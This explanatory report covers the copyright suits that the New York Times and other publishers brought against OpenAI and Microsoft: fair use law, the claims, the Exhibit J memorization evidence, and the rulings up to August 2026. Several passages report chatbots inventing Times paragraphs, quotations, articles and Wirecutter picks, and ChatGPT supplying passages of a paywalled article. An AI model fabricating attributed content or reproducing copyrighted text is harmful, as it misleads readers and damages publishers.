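# The New York Times and newspaper copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft

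## Copyright, fair use and how AI models use news articles

On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI. The newspaper accused both companies of copying its articles without permission to build and run large language models (LLMs). These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which enables them to write and answer questions. Other news publishers filed similar suits, including eight local newspapers led by the New York Daily News, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that publishes the magazine Mother Jones. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan now handles these cases together with suits by book authors.

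Congress wrote the fair use provision, the main law governing these lawsuits, in 1976, before generative AI existed. The most important precedents concern a telephone directory, a rap song, a magazine cover and a collection of scanned library books.

### What copyright covers in a news article

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute copies of it and prepare "derivative works" such as translations and abridgments. These rights cover only what the author created. The leading authority on this limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist, a publisher of regional telephone directories, used the listings of Rural, a small Kansas telephone company, after Rural refused to license them. Feist's directory had 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural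 had planted to detect copying. The Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and the first person to report a fact has discovered it, not created it. The Court expressly included the news of the day among the facts that anyone may use.

Copyright covers original expression, meaning wording that the author produced independently and with at least a little creativity. It also covers an original selection or arrangement of facts, though Rural's alphabetical order did not qualify.

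If a reporter discovers that a mayor has concealed a loan, a rival paper may report the loan in its own words the same afternoon, but it may not reprint the reporter's paragraphs. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said it cannot seriously be argued that people may freely copy news reports because they are factual.

*Feist* also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some courts had treated copyright as a reward for the labor of collecting facts. This especially affects news publishers, because much of the cost of an investigation goes into finding facts, while copyright protects the writing. The Times alleges that it has invested billions of dollars in its journalism, but under *Feist* that spending does not give it ownership of the facts it uncovers. To prove infringement, a publisher must show that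 it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work.

Articles also carry copyright management information (CMI), which includes the author's name, the title, the copyright notice and the terms of use. A separate federal statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids removing CMI in some circumstances, so a publisher can sue over the removal as well as the copying.

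### Four points at which copying can occur

The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copy their work when they gather text, when they train models on it, when a chatbot fetches articles live, and when it shows its answer. Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York described the process in his April 2025 opinion in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, drawing on the publishers' complaints.

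Building an AI language model starts with gathering text, which automated programs called crawlers copy from web pages and store in datasets. The complaints name WebText, which OpenAI built from millions of links posted by users of the forum Reddit, and Common Crawl, a third party's copy of a large part of the internet. A website's operator can post a file named robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, but a crawler can ignore it.

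To train a model, the developer holds copies of the articles in computer memory, converts the words into numbers and feeds the model part of an article. The model predicts the next word. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its prediction closer to the word the author wrote, and the process repeats across billions of examples. The filings generally use "pretraining" for the first and largest round of training, although Judge Stein's opinion uses the word for the gathering of text. Developers can later train the model on particular kinds of writing so that it imitates their style or content, which they call fine-tuning. The publishers allege that a model also "memorizes" some passages during training and can reproduce them later.

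Live retrieval lets a model answer using text that was not in its training data. When a user asks about last night's election, for example, the system queries a search engine, fetches text from the pages it finds and gives that text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The system can copy an article this way minutes after publication. Microsoft's Copilot does this through the company's search engine, Bing, and ChatGPT gained a similar feature, Browse with Bing, in May 2023. The publishers call the technique "grounding" or "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG).

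Output is the text the user sees. It may state a fact in new words, paraphrase an article closely, or repeat a passage word for word or nearly so, which the parties call regurgitation. The public does not see the copies that the companies make while gathering text and training models.

### The fair use defense

Copying protected wording without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. OpenAI and Microsoft rely on fair use, a doctrine that judges developed over more than two centuries and that Congress put into statute as section 107 of the Copyright Act. Under that section, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a court must consider four factors:

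1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was, compared with the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify as fair use. The House committee that reported the bill in 1976 thought a general definition was impossible and did not want to freeze the doctrine during rapid technological change. The section therefore has no formula for combining the factors, and judges weigh them together, case by case.

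Fair use is an affirmative defense, which means that the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, have to prove it. A gap in the evidence can hurt a defendant. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The justices held that a commercial parody could be fair use, but they sent the case back because the group had offered no evidence about the effect on the market for a non-parody rap version.

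*Campbell* also set the modern test for the first factor, which is whether the new work merely takes the place of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". Such an addition makes the use "transformative", and the more transformative the use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it. Parody has a good claim because a parodist must borrow from a song to mock it, but a satirist who borrows the song to mock something else needs some other justification.

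The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of this test in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for one-time use of her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made 16 works from it. After Prince died in 2016, the foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for the cover of a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol's version carried a new meaning, but the Court held that new meaning is not enough by itself. Almost every film adaptation adds new meaning to a novel, yet the right to make the film belongs to the novel's copyright owner. The Court treated transformation as a matter of degree and found that the two portraits, each licensed to illustrate a magazine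 story about Prince, served much the same purpose.

Both sides in the AI suits can draw on *Warhol*. The developers benefit because building a language model is a different activity from informing newspaper readers. But a chatbot's answer about the day's events has a purpose much closer to that of a news article, which helps the publishers' case.

In Warhol v. Goldsmith, the Supreme Court judged only the 2016 license to Condé Nast and expressed no view on whether Warhol could lawfully create, display or sell the pictures. Copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a court has to identify which use the plaintiff challenges. A court could therefore find that training an LLM on articles is fair use but reproducing an article in its output is not, and it could treat live retrieval differently from both.

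Whether training and output are separate uses is also disputed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed although the federal government is not a party to the suits, argues that training is a separate use and that nothing a chatbot later displays should count against it. The statement accepts that an output which reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be transformative. It criticizes a California judge's 2025 ruling on Meta's models for treating training and output as one continuous use. Treating them as one use lets a court weigh competition from a chatbot's answers when it decides whether the training was lawful. The training copies are much easier to defend when judged separately, because nobody outside the company reads them.

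### Google Books

Judges in other parts of the country have ruled on AI training since 2025, but their decisions do not bind a federal court in New York, which must follow the Second Circuit. The closest Second Circuit precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) predicts that this decision and *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), both by appeals judge Pierre Leval, will give Judge Stein substantial guidance.

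Starting in 2004, Google scanned more than 20 million books from major research libraries, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. It kept a complete image of each book, extracted the text and built a searchable index. It also let each library download copies of the books that the library had supplied.

The public saw far less. A search for a word returned a list of the books that contained it, the number of times it appeared in each, and at most three "snippets" from each book, normally an eighth of a page each. Repeating the search, even from another computer, produced the same three. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted, and removed any book from snippet view if the copyright holder asked. The authors'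 lawyers had researchers run searches for weeks to recover as much text as they could. They always got less than 16% of a book, mostly in scattered fragments.

The Second Circuit held that Google's copying of books for its search tool and its display of snippets were fair use. The court found the purpose highly transformative because the tool gave people information about books that they could not otherwise get. Snippets served the same purpose by showing, for example, that the "Einstein" mentioned 39 times in a book is the author's cat. Google's profit motive did not outweigh this transformative purpose. Google was also allowed to copy whole books, since a search of partial copies would be unreliable. On the third fair use factor, the amount used, the judges looked mainly at how much text reached the public in a form that could compete with the book.

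On the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the judges conceded that snippets would cost authors some sales. They gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio. If a snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, the student no longer needs the book. But copyright does not protect facts, so such losses carry little weight. The factor counts against fair use only when the copying has a meaningful effect on the market by giving people a significant substitute for the author's expression.

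Much of this reasoning favors AI developers. The opinion allows a for-profit company to copy entire works for a new purpose if it keeps the copies out of public view. A chatbot that answers the Roosevelt question in its own words uses nothing that copyright protects. The Department of Justice relies heavily on the opinion.

The publishers can draw on the limits that the judges attached to their ruling for Google. The judges approved snippet view "at least as presently structured", after reviewing each of Google's restrictions, and said that showing a continuous block of 16% of a book would raise a very different question. They added that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had made the digitized books themselves available to the public. The transformative purpose they recognized was to provide information about the originals, whereas an LLM's main function is to produce new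 text. News articles are also short. The opening paragraphs of a report may contain most of what a reader came for, which makes it more like the dictionaries and cookbooks that Google left out of snippet view than like a biography. The difficulty for the publishers is that readers often come for facts, which copyright does not protect.

### How the suits proceed

A federal civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a claim can survive this stage without being proved. In discovery, the two sides exchange documents and data and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a decision without trial on points where the material facts are not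 genuinely in dispute. Any remaining issues go to trial, and the losing side can appeal. In the Google Books case, authors sued in September 2005, lost at summary judgment in November 2013 and lost their appeal in October 2015, all without a trial.

The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft form a multidistrict litigation (MDL), No. 25-md-3143, which puts similar federal cases before one judge for pretrial work. Judge Stein decides motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who assists the district judges, supervises discovery and settles disputes over what evidence each side must preserve and hand over. A party can ask Judge Stein to review Wang's orders.

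## The New York Times complaint of December 2023

### Failed talks and the filing

The New York Times contacted Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023 to object to the use of its articles in AI products and to explore a settlement. It wanted payment and technical limits on what the products could do with its journalism. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) states that the newspaper had spent months seeking "fair value" for its content, and that it had a history of working with technology companies, including Google, Meta and Apple, which used its articles in their news products.

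The Times already sold permission to copy its work through the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing agency. A business could pay about ten dollars to photocopy an article, or several thousand to post one on a commercial website for up to a year. But the newspaper said it had never given anyone permission to use its articles for generative AI. OpenAI reached agreements with other news organizations in 2023, including the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer.

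The two sides disagree about how the talks were going. The Times told the court they had not led to a resolution. After the filing, OpenAI said the conversations had been "productive and moving forward constructively", according to GZERO Media. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a web page that OpenAI still updates, says the company learned of the suit by reading The Times.

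The Times filed the suit, No. 23-cv-11195, in federal district court in Manhattan on December 27, 2023, and demanded a jury trial. A spokesperson for the newspaper told Fortune (2023) that the law required OpenAI and Microsoft to get permission before using its work commercially, and that they had not done so.

### Why The Times sued Microsoft

The defendants are Microsoft and eight OpenAI companies. Microsoft's investment entitled it to 75% of the profits of OpenAI's main for-profit company until it had recovered its money, and to a 49% stake after that. Investors are not normally liable for what a company does, so The Times had to connect Microsoft to the copying itself.

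Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained every GPT model after GPT-1, including a system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips that it built exclusively for OpenAI. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), which was proposed in June 2026 and keeps most of the earlier wording, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the relationship: "We are below them, above them, around them." The Times alleges that Microsoft helped choose the training data, or at least knew what was in it and could have stopped OpenAI from using particular works.

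Microsoft also ran its own GPT-4 chatbot, Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot. The Times could therefore accuse Microsoft of showing copied articles to users, whatever its role in training. Microsoft was also much better able to pay a large judgment. Its market value was $2.8 trillion when The Times sued, while OpenAI's revenue was about $80 million a month.

### The copyright claims

The complaint has seven counts. The first alleges direct infringement by all the defendants, a claim that requires proof of ownership and copying. To show ownership, The Times said that it had registered the copyright in its print edition every day for more than a century and that it owned over 3 million registered works. To show copying, it cited datasets such as WebText, in which its website was the fifth-largest source.

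The New York Times alleges infringement at every stage, from gathering text to showing answers, and says both companies are responsible for the training copies made on Microsoft's computers. The Times also argues that a model that has memorized an article is an unauthorized copy of that article. If a court accepted this argument, storing or running the model could infringe even if no user saw the text.

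The complaint gives examples of output from the products that readers use. When a user complained of being "paywalled out" of "Snow Fall", a prizewinning 2012 article about an avalanche, ChatGPT supplied passages from it. Other examples involve articles published after April 2023, the training data cutoff for the newest GPT-4 model at the time, so the text must have come from live retrieval. Bing Chat quoted at length from an October 2023 report on what Hamas knew about Israel's military. ChatGPT's browsing feature reproduced the first two paragraphs of an article about a woman who had been shoved into a subway train.

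The second count is vicarious infringement. A defendant is vicariously liable for another party's infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise that party and profited directly from the infringement. The Times alleges that Microsoft controlled the computing platform and profited by putting OpenAI's models into its own products. It makes a similar claim against the OpenAI parent companies for the conduct of their subsidiaries.

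The third and fourth counts allege contributory infringement, which covers a defendant who helps someone else infringe. According to The New York Times' *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), courts in New York recognized three versions of this claim in 2023. A defendant could be liable for encouraging infringement, for supplying a product tailored to it, or for knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it. The Times alleged material contribution in both counts. It claimed that Microsoft contributed to OpenAI's infringement, chiefly by building and running the computers.

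The Times also made an alternative claim, in case a court decided that the user who enters a prompt, rather than the company, copies the article. It argued that OpenAI and Microsoft would then have contributed to their users' infringement by building models that could reproduce Times articles. Without this claim, the companies might have escaped liability for the models' output by arguing that their users did the copying.

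### Copyright notices

The fifth count concerns the removal of copyright management information (CMI). According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a publisher must show that it attached CMI to its works and that the defendant intentionally removed it, with reasonable grounds to know that the removal would cause, assist or conceal infringement.

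The Times put a copyright notice and a link to its terms of use on every page of its websites. It argued that the training process, by design, does not preserve this information, and that the chatbots reproduced articles without it. After Judge Stein found the claim insufficient in April 2025, The Times gave a more specific account. OpenAI had disclosed that it used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract text from web pages for WebText. Dragnet separates the main body of an article from the rest of the page, including the footer where the copyright notice appears, and it usually misses the byline and title. Newspaper can keep the author and title, but The Times alleges that OpenAI chose not to keep them so that the text from both programs would be consistent. The Times infers from this that OpenAI's engineers knew what they were removing.

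### Wirecutter and the unfair competition claim

The sixth count is unfair competition by misappropriation under New York law, which lawyers often call "hot news" misappropriation. The claim gives a business a limited remedy when a competitor takes time-sensitive information that was costly to gather and uses it to compete. The Times applied it to its news and to Wirecutter, the product review site it bought in 2016.

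Wirecutter's staff spend tens of thousands of hours a year testing products. The site earns most of its revenue from commissions, which merchants pay when a reader clicks a link in a review and buys the product. If a chatbot gives the recommendation, the reader has less reason to visit Wirecutter, which earns nothing unless the reader buys through its link.

The Times showed that ChatGPT's browsing feature could list all four of Wirecutter's recommended kitchen scales and explain the choices, copying substantially from the review. Bing Chat named all three of Wirecutter's recommended cordless vacuum cleaners and reproduced much of the article's first paragraph. A bare list of recommended products has little copyright protection, if any. The Times tried to protect such lists with an unfair competition claim, which Judge Stein dismissed in April 2025.

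### False attributions and the trademark claim

The seventh count is trademark dilution by tarnishment. The owner of a famous trademark can sue when someone else's commercial use of the mark harms its reputation, even if no customer is confused about who made the product. The Times based this claim on cases in which chatbots attributed invented material to it:

- A user asked Bing Chat for the sixth paragraph of an article about working conditions at Amazon. It produced a paragraph that The Times had never published, with made-up quotations from Moira Forbes, the daughter of the publisher Steve Forbes.
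- Asked for the 15 heart-healthy foods in a linked Times article, Bing Chat listed 15, including red wine. The article contained no such list and did not mention 12 of the foods.
- A GPT model cited a January 2020 Times article linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. No such article exists.
- GPT-4 added two office chairs to Wirecutter's recommendations that Wirecutter had not recommended.

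These examples do not support the copyright claims, since a made-up paragraph copies nothing. The New York Times conceded this about the Amazon article, noting that Bing Chat would have infringed its copyright if the paragraph had been real. The examples are still relevant to the newspaper's business, because readers pay for reporting that editors have checked, and a false article under the newspaper's name could weaken their trust in the real ones.

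### Exhibit J

The main evidence of memorization is Exhibit J, a 127-page attachment with one hundred examples of GPT-4 output set beside the original articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, called the exhibit even more impressive than the complaint.

For each example in the exhibit, The New York Times (2023) says its team divided an article into two parts and gave GPT-4 the first. The exhibit compares GPT-4's continuation with the rest of the published article, and long passages are identical in every example.

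The first example is "How the U.S. Lost Out on iPhone Work", a January 2012 article about Apple moving its manufacturing overseas. For the series that included the article, The Times had contacted hundreds of current and former Apple executives and obtained information from more than six dozen insiders. Given the article's opening, GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of the published text nearly word for word. Another example comes from a 2019 series on predatory loans to New York taxi drivers. That series took 18 months and 600 interviews.

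The matching passages in the exhibit were not in the prompts, so GPT-4 must have retained them in some form from its training. This is strong evidence that OpenAI trained the model on copies of these articles, but much weaker evidence that people use ChatGPT to avoid paying for The Times, since someone who enters the first part of an article already has part of it. The exhibit also cannot show how often GPT-4 reproduces articles this way, because it contains one hundred successes and does not count the failures.

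### The relief The Times sought

The Times asked for compensation for its losses, the defendants' profits, and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. It wrote that the companies owed "billions of dollars", but Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023) noted that the newspaper did not demand a specific sum. The Times also asked for its legal fees and a permanent injunction against further infringement.

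The Times's most drastic request was for the destruction of every GPT or other large language model, and every training dataset, that incorporates its works. The Copyright Act allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, but unless the court accepted the argument that a model is itself a copy, the order might cover only the datasets. According to The Times, every GPT model from GPT-2 onward was trained on its articles, so an order covering the models would have forced OpenAI to delete its main products and train new ones without those articles. Even a small chance of such an order would give the newspaper a strong position in settlement talks.

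### How OpenAI and Microsoft responded

OpenAI published a longer response on January 8, 2024, saying that The Times was "not telling the full story", as Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg. The company described regurgitation as a rare bug that it was working to eliminate. It said that the newspaper's examples appeared to come from old articles that many other websites had reposted, and that The Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts. OpenAI argued that its models did not usually regurgitate even when prompted this way, so The Times must have told the model to do so or picked its examples from many attempts. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had conceded using The Times's work to build ChatGPT, and that this was not fair use.

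In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case. It accused The Times of using "deceptive prompts", according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. Law360 reported that OpenAI also alleged the newspaper had hired someone to hack its products. OpenAI said in the motion that the results in Exhibit J took tens of thousands of attempts. Crosby replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying.

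OpenAI's objection has some merit on frequency. If The Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to find one hundred examples, an ordinary user would rarely see such output, and OpenAI later reported finding only 24 verbatim instances in a sample of 20 million conversations. But the objection does not explain where the matching text came from, since no prompt can make a model reproduce hundreds of words it has never encountered. The old articles OpenAI mentioned may well have been easier to memorize because copies were all over the internet, but The Times would still own the copyright in them.

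The parties were still fighting over the exhibit two years later. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Wang to make The Times hand over the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, which could show how many attempts failed. The company also wanted to question the newspaper's consultant under oath.

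Microsoft filed its own motion in March 2024 and compared language models to the video recorder. Film studios had warned in the early 1980s that home recording would ruin them, and had sued Sony over its Betamax recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 because the machine had substantial lawful uses, and the studios went on to earn large sums from home video. Microsoft argued that The Times was making similarly exaggerated predictions about AI. Crosby replied that the makers of video recorders had not needed to copy films on a massive scale to build their machines.

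The comparison works best against the claim that Microsoft is responsible for what users do with a chatbot, which resembles the studios' claim against Sony. It is much less useful against the training claim, because there The Times accuses the companies of doing the copying themselves. The two motions mostly did not challenge that accusation. OpenAI challenged direct infringement only for copying more than three years before the suit, and the fair use defense had to wait for summary judgment.

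### How the complaint had changed by August 2026

The Times amended its complaint in August 2024 to add more works, bringing the total to more than 10 million. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that the amendment made no new legal claims. In their *Response to Defendants’ Motion to Consolidate* of October 2024, The New York Times and Daily News called their claims the broadest of the New York suits because they covered live retrieval and output as well as training. A second amended complaint followed Judge Stein's ruling of April 2025.

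The next changes came from the Supreme Court's March 25, 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, in which record companies had tried to hold an internet provider liable for its customers' illegal file sharing. The justices held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. The ruling eliminated the material contribution theory that both of The Times's contributory counts relied on.

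In June 2026 the newspaper offered to drop its claim about infringement by users and, to simplify the case, its trademark claim. It wanted to keep a contributory claim against Microsoft on a new basis, alleging that the company had encouraged OpenAI to infringe and had given it tools tailored to infringement. The New York Times argued that it had acted within three months of *Cox* and needed no further evidence from the defendants. The public version of its filing redacts most of the evidence for the new allegations.

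On August 6, Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News group amend their contributory infringement claims against Microsoft, finding that they had not shown good cause for the change "at this late stage of the litigations", as quoted in MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) excerpts the order, which permanently dismissed the trademark claim and the contributory claims based on users' infringement. Judge Stein also repeated that material contribution "is not a valid theory" of liability, as Microsoft (2026) noted in a later motion in the authors' suits. Rejecting that theory removed the legal basis for the original claim that Microsoft had contributed to OpenAI's infringement.

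The Times filed its third amended complaint on August 21, 2026, within the fifteen days the judge had allowed. Its main remaining claims were direct and vicarious copyright infringement against both companies and removal of copyright management information (CMI) against OpenAI alone. Microsoft still faced claims over its own alleged copying and its alleged control over OpenAI's copying, but no longer over assisting OpenAI.

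The models at issue are now old. In the June draft, the detailed allegations concern GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the ChatGPT and Microsoft products built on them. GPT-5 appears only in an allegation, kept from earlier versions, that the companies were copying Times articles to train it or would soon begin. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5.2, by late 2025.

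## The other publishers' suits, their consolidation and the first rulings

### Four more suits in 2024

Three news websites filed suit in February 2024, two months after The Times. Raw Story and AlterNet, which cover politics, sued OpenAI together, and The Intercept, an investigative site, sued both OpenAI and Microsoft. All three sued only under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, over the removal of copyright management information (CMI), and did not allege copyright infringement. Two federal judges in Manhattan disagreed about whether such a claim could proceed. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the Raw Story suit in November 2024, while Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept continue its suit against OpenAI.

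Eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued OpenAI and Microsoft on April 30, 2024: the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel, the South Florida Sun Sentinel, the San Jose Mercury News, The Denver Post, the Orange County Register and the St. Paul Pioneer Press. Alden, an investment firm, owns more than 60 daily papers through MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The eight papers sued on the same grounds as The Times and added a trademark claim under New York state law.

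The Times had negotiated for months before suing. The Alden papers chose to sue without trying to negotiate, according to a source familiar with the publishers cited in Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024). Scripps News' *8 US newspapers sue ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement* includes OpenAI's reply that it had not previously been aware of Alden's concerns.

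The Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) sued both companies on June 27, 2024. CIR, which calls itself the oldest nonprofit newsroom in the country, runs Mother Jones and the website and radio show Reveal. It made fewer claims than the newspapers. It alleged direct infringement, contributory infringement and CMI violations, but made no trademark or unfair competition claims. It also made a new argument, that chatbots infringe when they summarize an article in detail, often as a bulleted list. CIR called these summaries "abridgments", a word that also appears in the Copyright Act's list of adaptations that a copyright owner controls.

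In September 2024 Judge Stein merged the Times and Daily News suits for discovery and other pretrial work, saying this would make life "easier for everybody". He left open whether they would have separate trials. A month later OpenAI and Microsoft asked him to add CIR's case. Their *Memorandum of Law* (2024) argued that the same witnesses would otherwise have to testify several times, and quoted CIR's statement that the three cases shared their basic legal theories and factual allegations.

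CIR objected to the timetable. Discovery in its case had opened on October 1, and the interim deadline in the merged suits was December 20. That deadline proved too early for all the parties, and the court later set February 27, 2026 as the end of fact discovery.

### Why the cases went to Manhattan

In December 2024 OpenAI asked for a much larger merger, with one judge in California handling all the cases. Authors had sued it in northern California as well as New York. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted California because it had designed and trained its models there and most of the relevant documents were there. The decision belonged to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, the group of federal judges who create MDLs.

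OpenAI had little support for merging the suits in California. Microsoft favored a merger but was content with either district. The plaintiffs in *Millette*, who make YouTube videos and allege that OpenAI trained its models on the transcripts, also preferred California. Every other plaintiff who responded opposed the merger.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated April 3, sets out their objections. They said the cases were too different, because the authors complained about the use of their books in training, while the newspapers also complained about what chatbots showed users. They added that Judge Stein and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California were already coordinating discovery informally, and that the cases had advanced too far for merging them to help.

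The panel consolidated the cases anyway. Every plaintiff needed evidence about how OpenAI had designed and trained its models, and the defendants had already handed over petabytes of training data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The lawyers had taken only four depositions and expected at least forty more in the class actions alone. They had failed to agree on how to avoid questioning the same witnesses twice, and spent much of the hearing blaming each other. The panel thought a single judge could resolve that dispute and avoid conflicting rulings.

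The panel chose New York because eight of the twelve cases were already there, six of them before Judge Stein, and he and Magistrate Judge Wang knew the litigation well. The news publishers had proposed, as a fallback, that the panel group only their own suits in Manhattan. The panel called this a "nonstarter" because those suits were already in one district and it can only combine cases from different districts.

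The cases were therefore merged, as OpenAI wanted, but in New York, where it did not want them. Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told Bloomberg Government that people generally see the northern California court as friendly to technology companies. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had represented Meta in an AI copyright case, thought the move created "significant risk" for OpenAI. On the other hand, the Second Circuit's Google Books decision binds Judge Stein, and Tyler Ochoa of Santa Clara University considered it much closer to these facts than the *Warhol* case. Peter Henderson of Princeton pointed out that having one judge also gives the plaintiffs fewer chances to find an argument that works.

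The transfer covers only pretrial work. The four cases from California would return there for trial, but Judge Stein could end them first at summary judgment.

### News publishers and authors side by side

Five of the twelve cases came from news publishers: The Times, the Daily News group, CIR, The Intercept and Raw Story. The other seven came from authors and, in *Millette*, from makers of YouTube videos. Most of these seven are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first decide whether the members' claims have enough in common to proceed as one case. The news publishers sue only over their own works, so they do not need this approval, and each can settle without the others.

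On April 30, 2025, Judge Stein paused all deadlines until a conference on May 22 but let the parties keep exchanging documents (*Case Management Order No. 1*, 2025). He also said that he intended to appoint lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and asked how many sets they needed. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI wanted the plaintiffs to choose one lead attorney, but the plaintiffs preferred a committee with lawyers from each case. The parties also put a combined complaint for the class actions on the agenda in their *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025).

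The plaintiffs have since worked largely in two groups, the news plaintiffs and the class plaintiffs. Both seek evidence from the same companies about the same models, but each group files its own briefs, including at summary judgment. Separate briefs suit the groups because their works differ. Bhamati Viswanathan, a professor at New England Law, told Bloomberg Government that news articles have to get past copyright's distinction between facts and expression, while novels are closer to the purely creative work that copyright protects most strongly. The authors could therefore win on an issue even if the newspapers lose on it.

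Judge McMahon had already dismissed Raw Story's case when it came to Judge Stein. Raw Story then asked Stein to reconsider, arguing that McMahon's decision conflicted with his own (Loeb & Loeb, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

### The opinion of April 4, 2025

One day after the panel's order, Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on the motions to dismiss in the Times, Daily News and CIR cases. The companies had not challenged most of the direct infringement claims or any of the vicarious infringement claims, so those went ahead without a ruling. The table gives his rulings on the claims they did challenge.

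| Claim | Plaintiffs | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement more than three years before the suit | The Times, Daily News group | Went ahead |
| Contributory infringement, through users | All three | Went ahead |
| Unfair competition | The Times, Daily News group | Dismissed permanently |
| Trademark dilution, federal and New York law | Four Daily News papers | Went ahead |
| Infringement through summaries | CIR | Dismissed permanently |
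| Removal of CMI | All three | Went ahead against OpenAI only, for the Daily News group and CIR |

### The three-year deadline

A copyright owner has three years to sue. OpenAI built the training datasets for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020, so it argued that The Times and the Daily News group had waited too long to sue over them.

Federal courts in New York start the three-year period for suing when the copyright owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it with due diligence. Under this "discovery rule", a publisher has no general duty to search the internet for copies of its work. The defendant must point to specific facts that would have prompted the publisher to look. OpenAI had to prove that The Times should have known about the infringement by December 27, 2020, and the Daily News group by April 30, 2021, three years before each sued.

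OpenAI's main evidence was two articles from 2020. A May article on Microsoft's website described AI models that learn by examining billions of public web pages. In November, The Times itself reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Judge Stein found neither sufficient, because OpenAI had not explained why a newspaper would have known about Microsoft's article, and The Times's report did not make clear that OpenAI had copied the plaintiffs' own work. He noted the allegation that OpenAI became a household name only after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI also suggested that a sophisticated publisher should have acted faster, but the Second Circuit had rejected a special rule for sophisticated plaintiffs in 2024.

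OpenAI can raise the deadline defense again if discovery produces better evidence. The November 2020 report helps OpenAI because it shows that at least one Times reporter understood how the company trained its models. But someone could know that OpenAI used text from across the internet without knowing that it had used Times articles. Internal emails from 2020 about Times articles in the training data would be much stronger evidence.

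The ruling kept the claims over the oldest copying in the case. It also kept the CMI claims about WebText, because Judge Stein rejected on the same grounds the argument that they were filed too late.

### Copying by users

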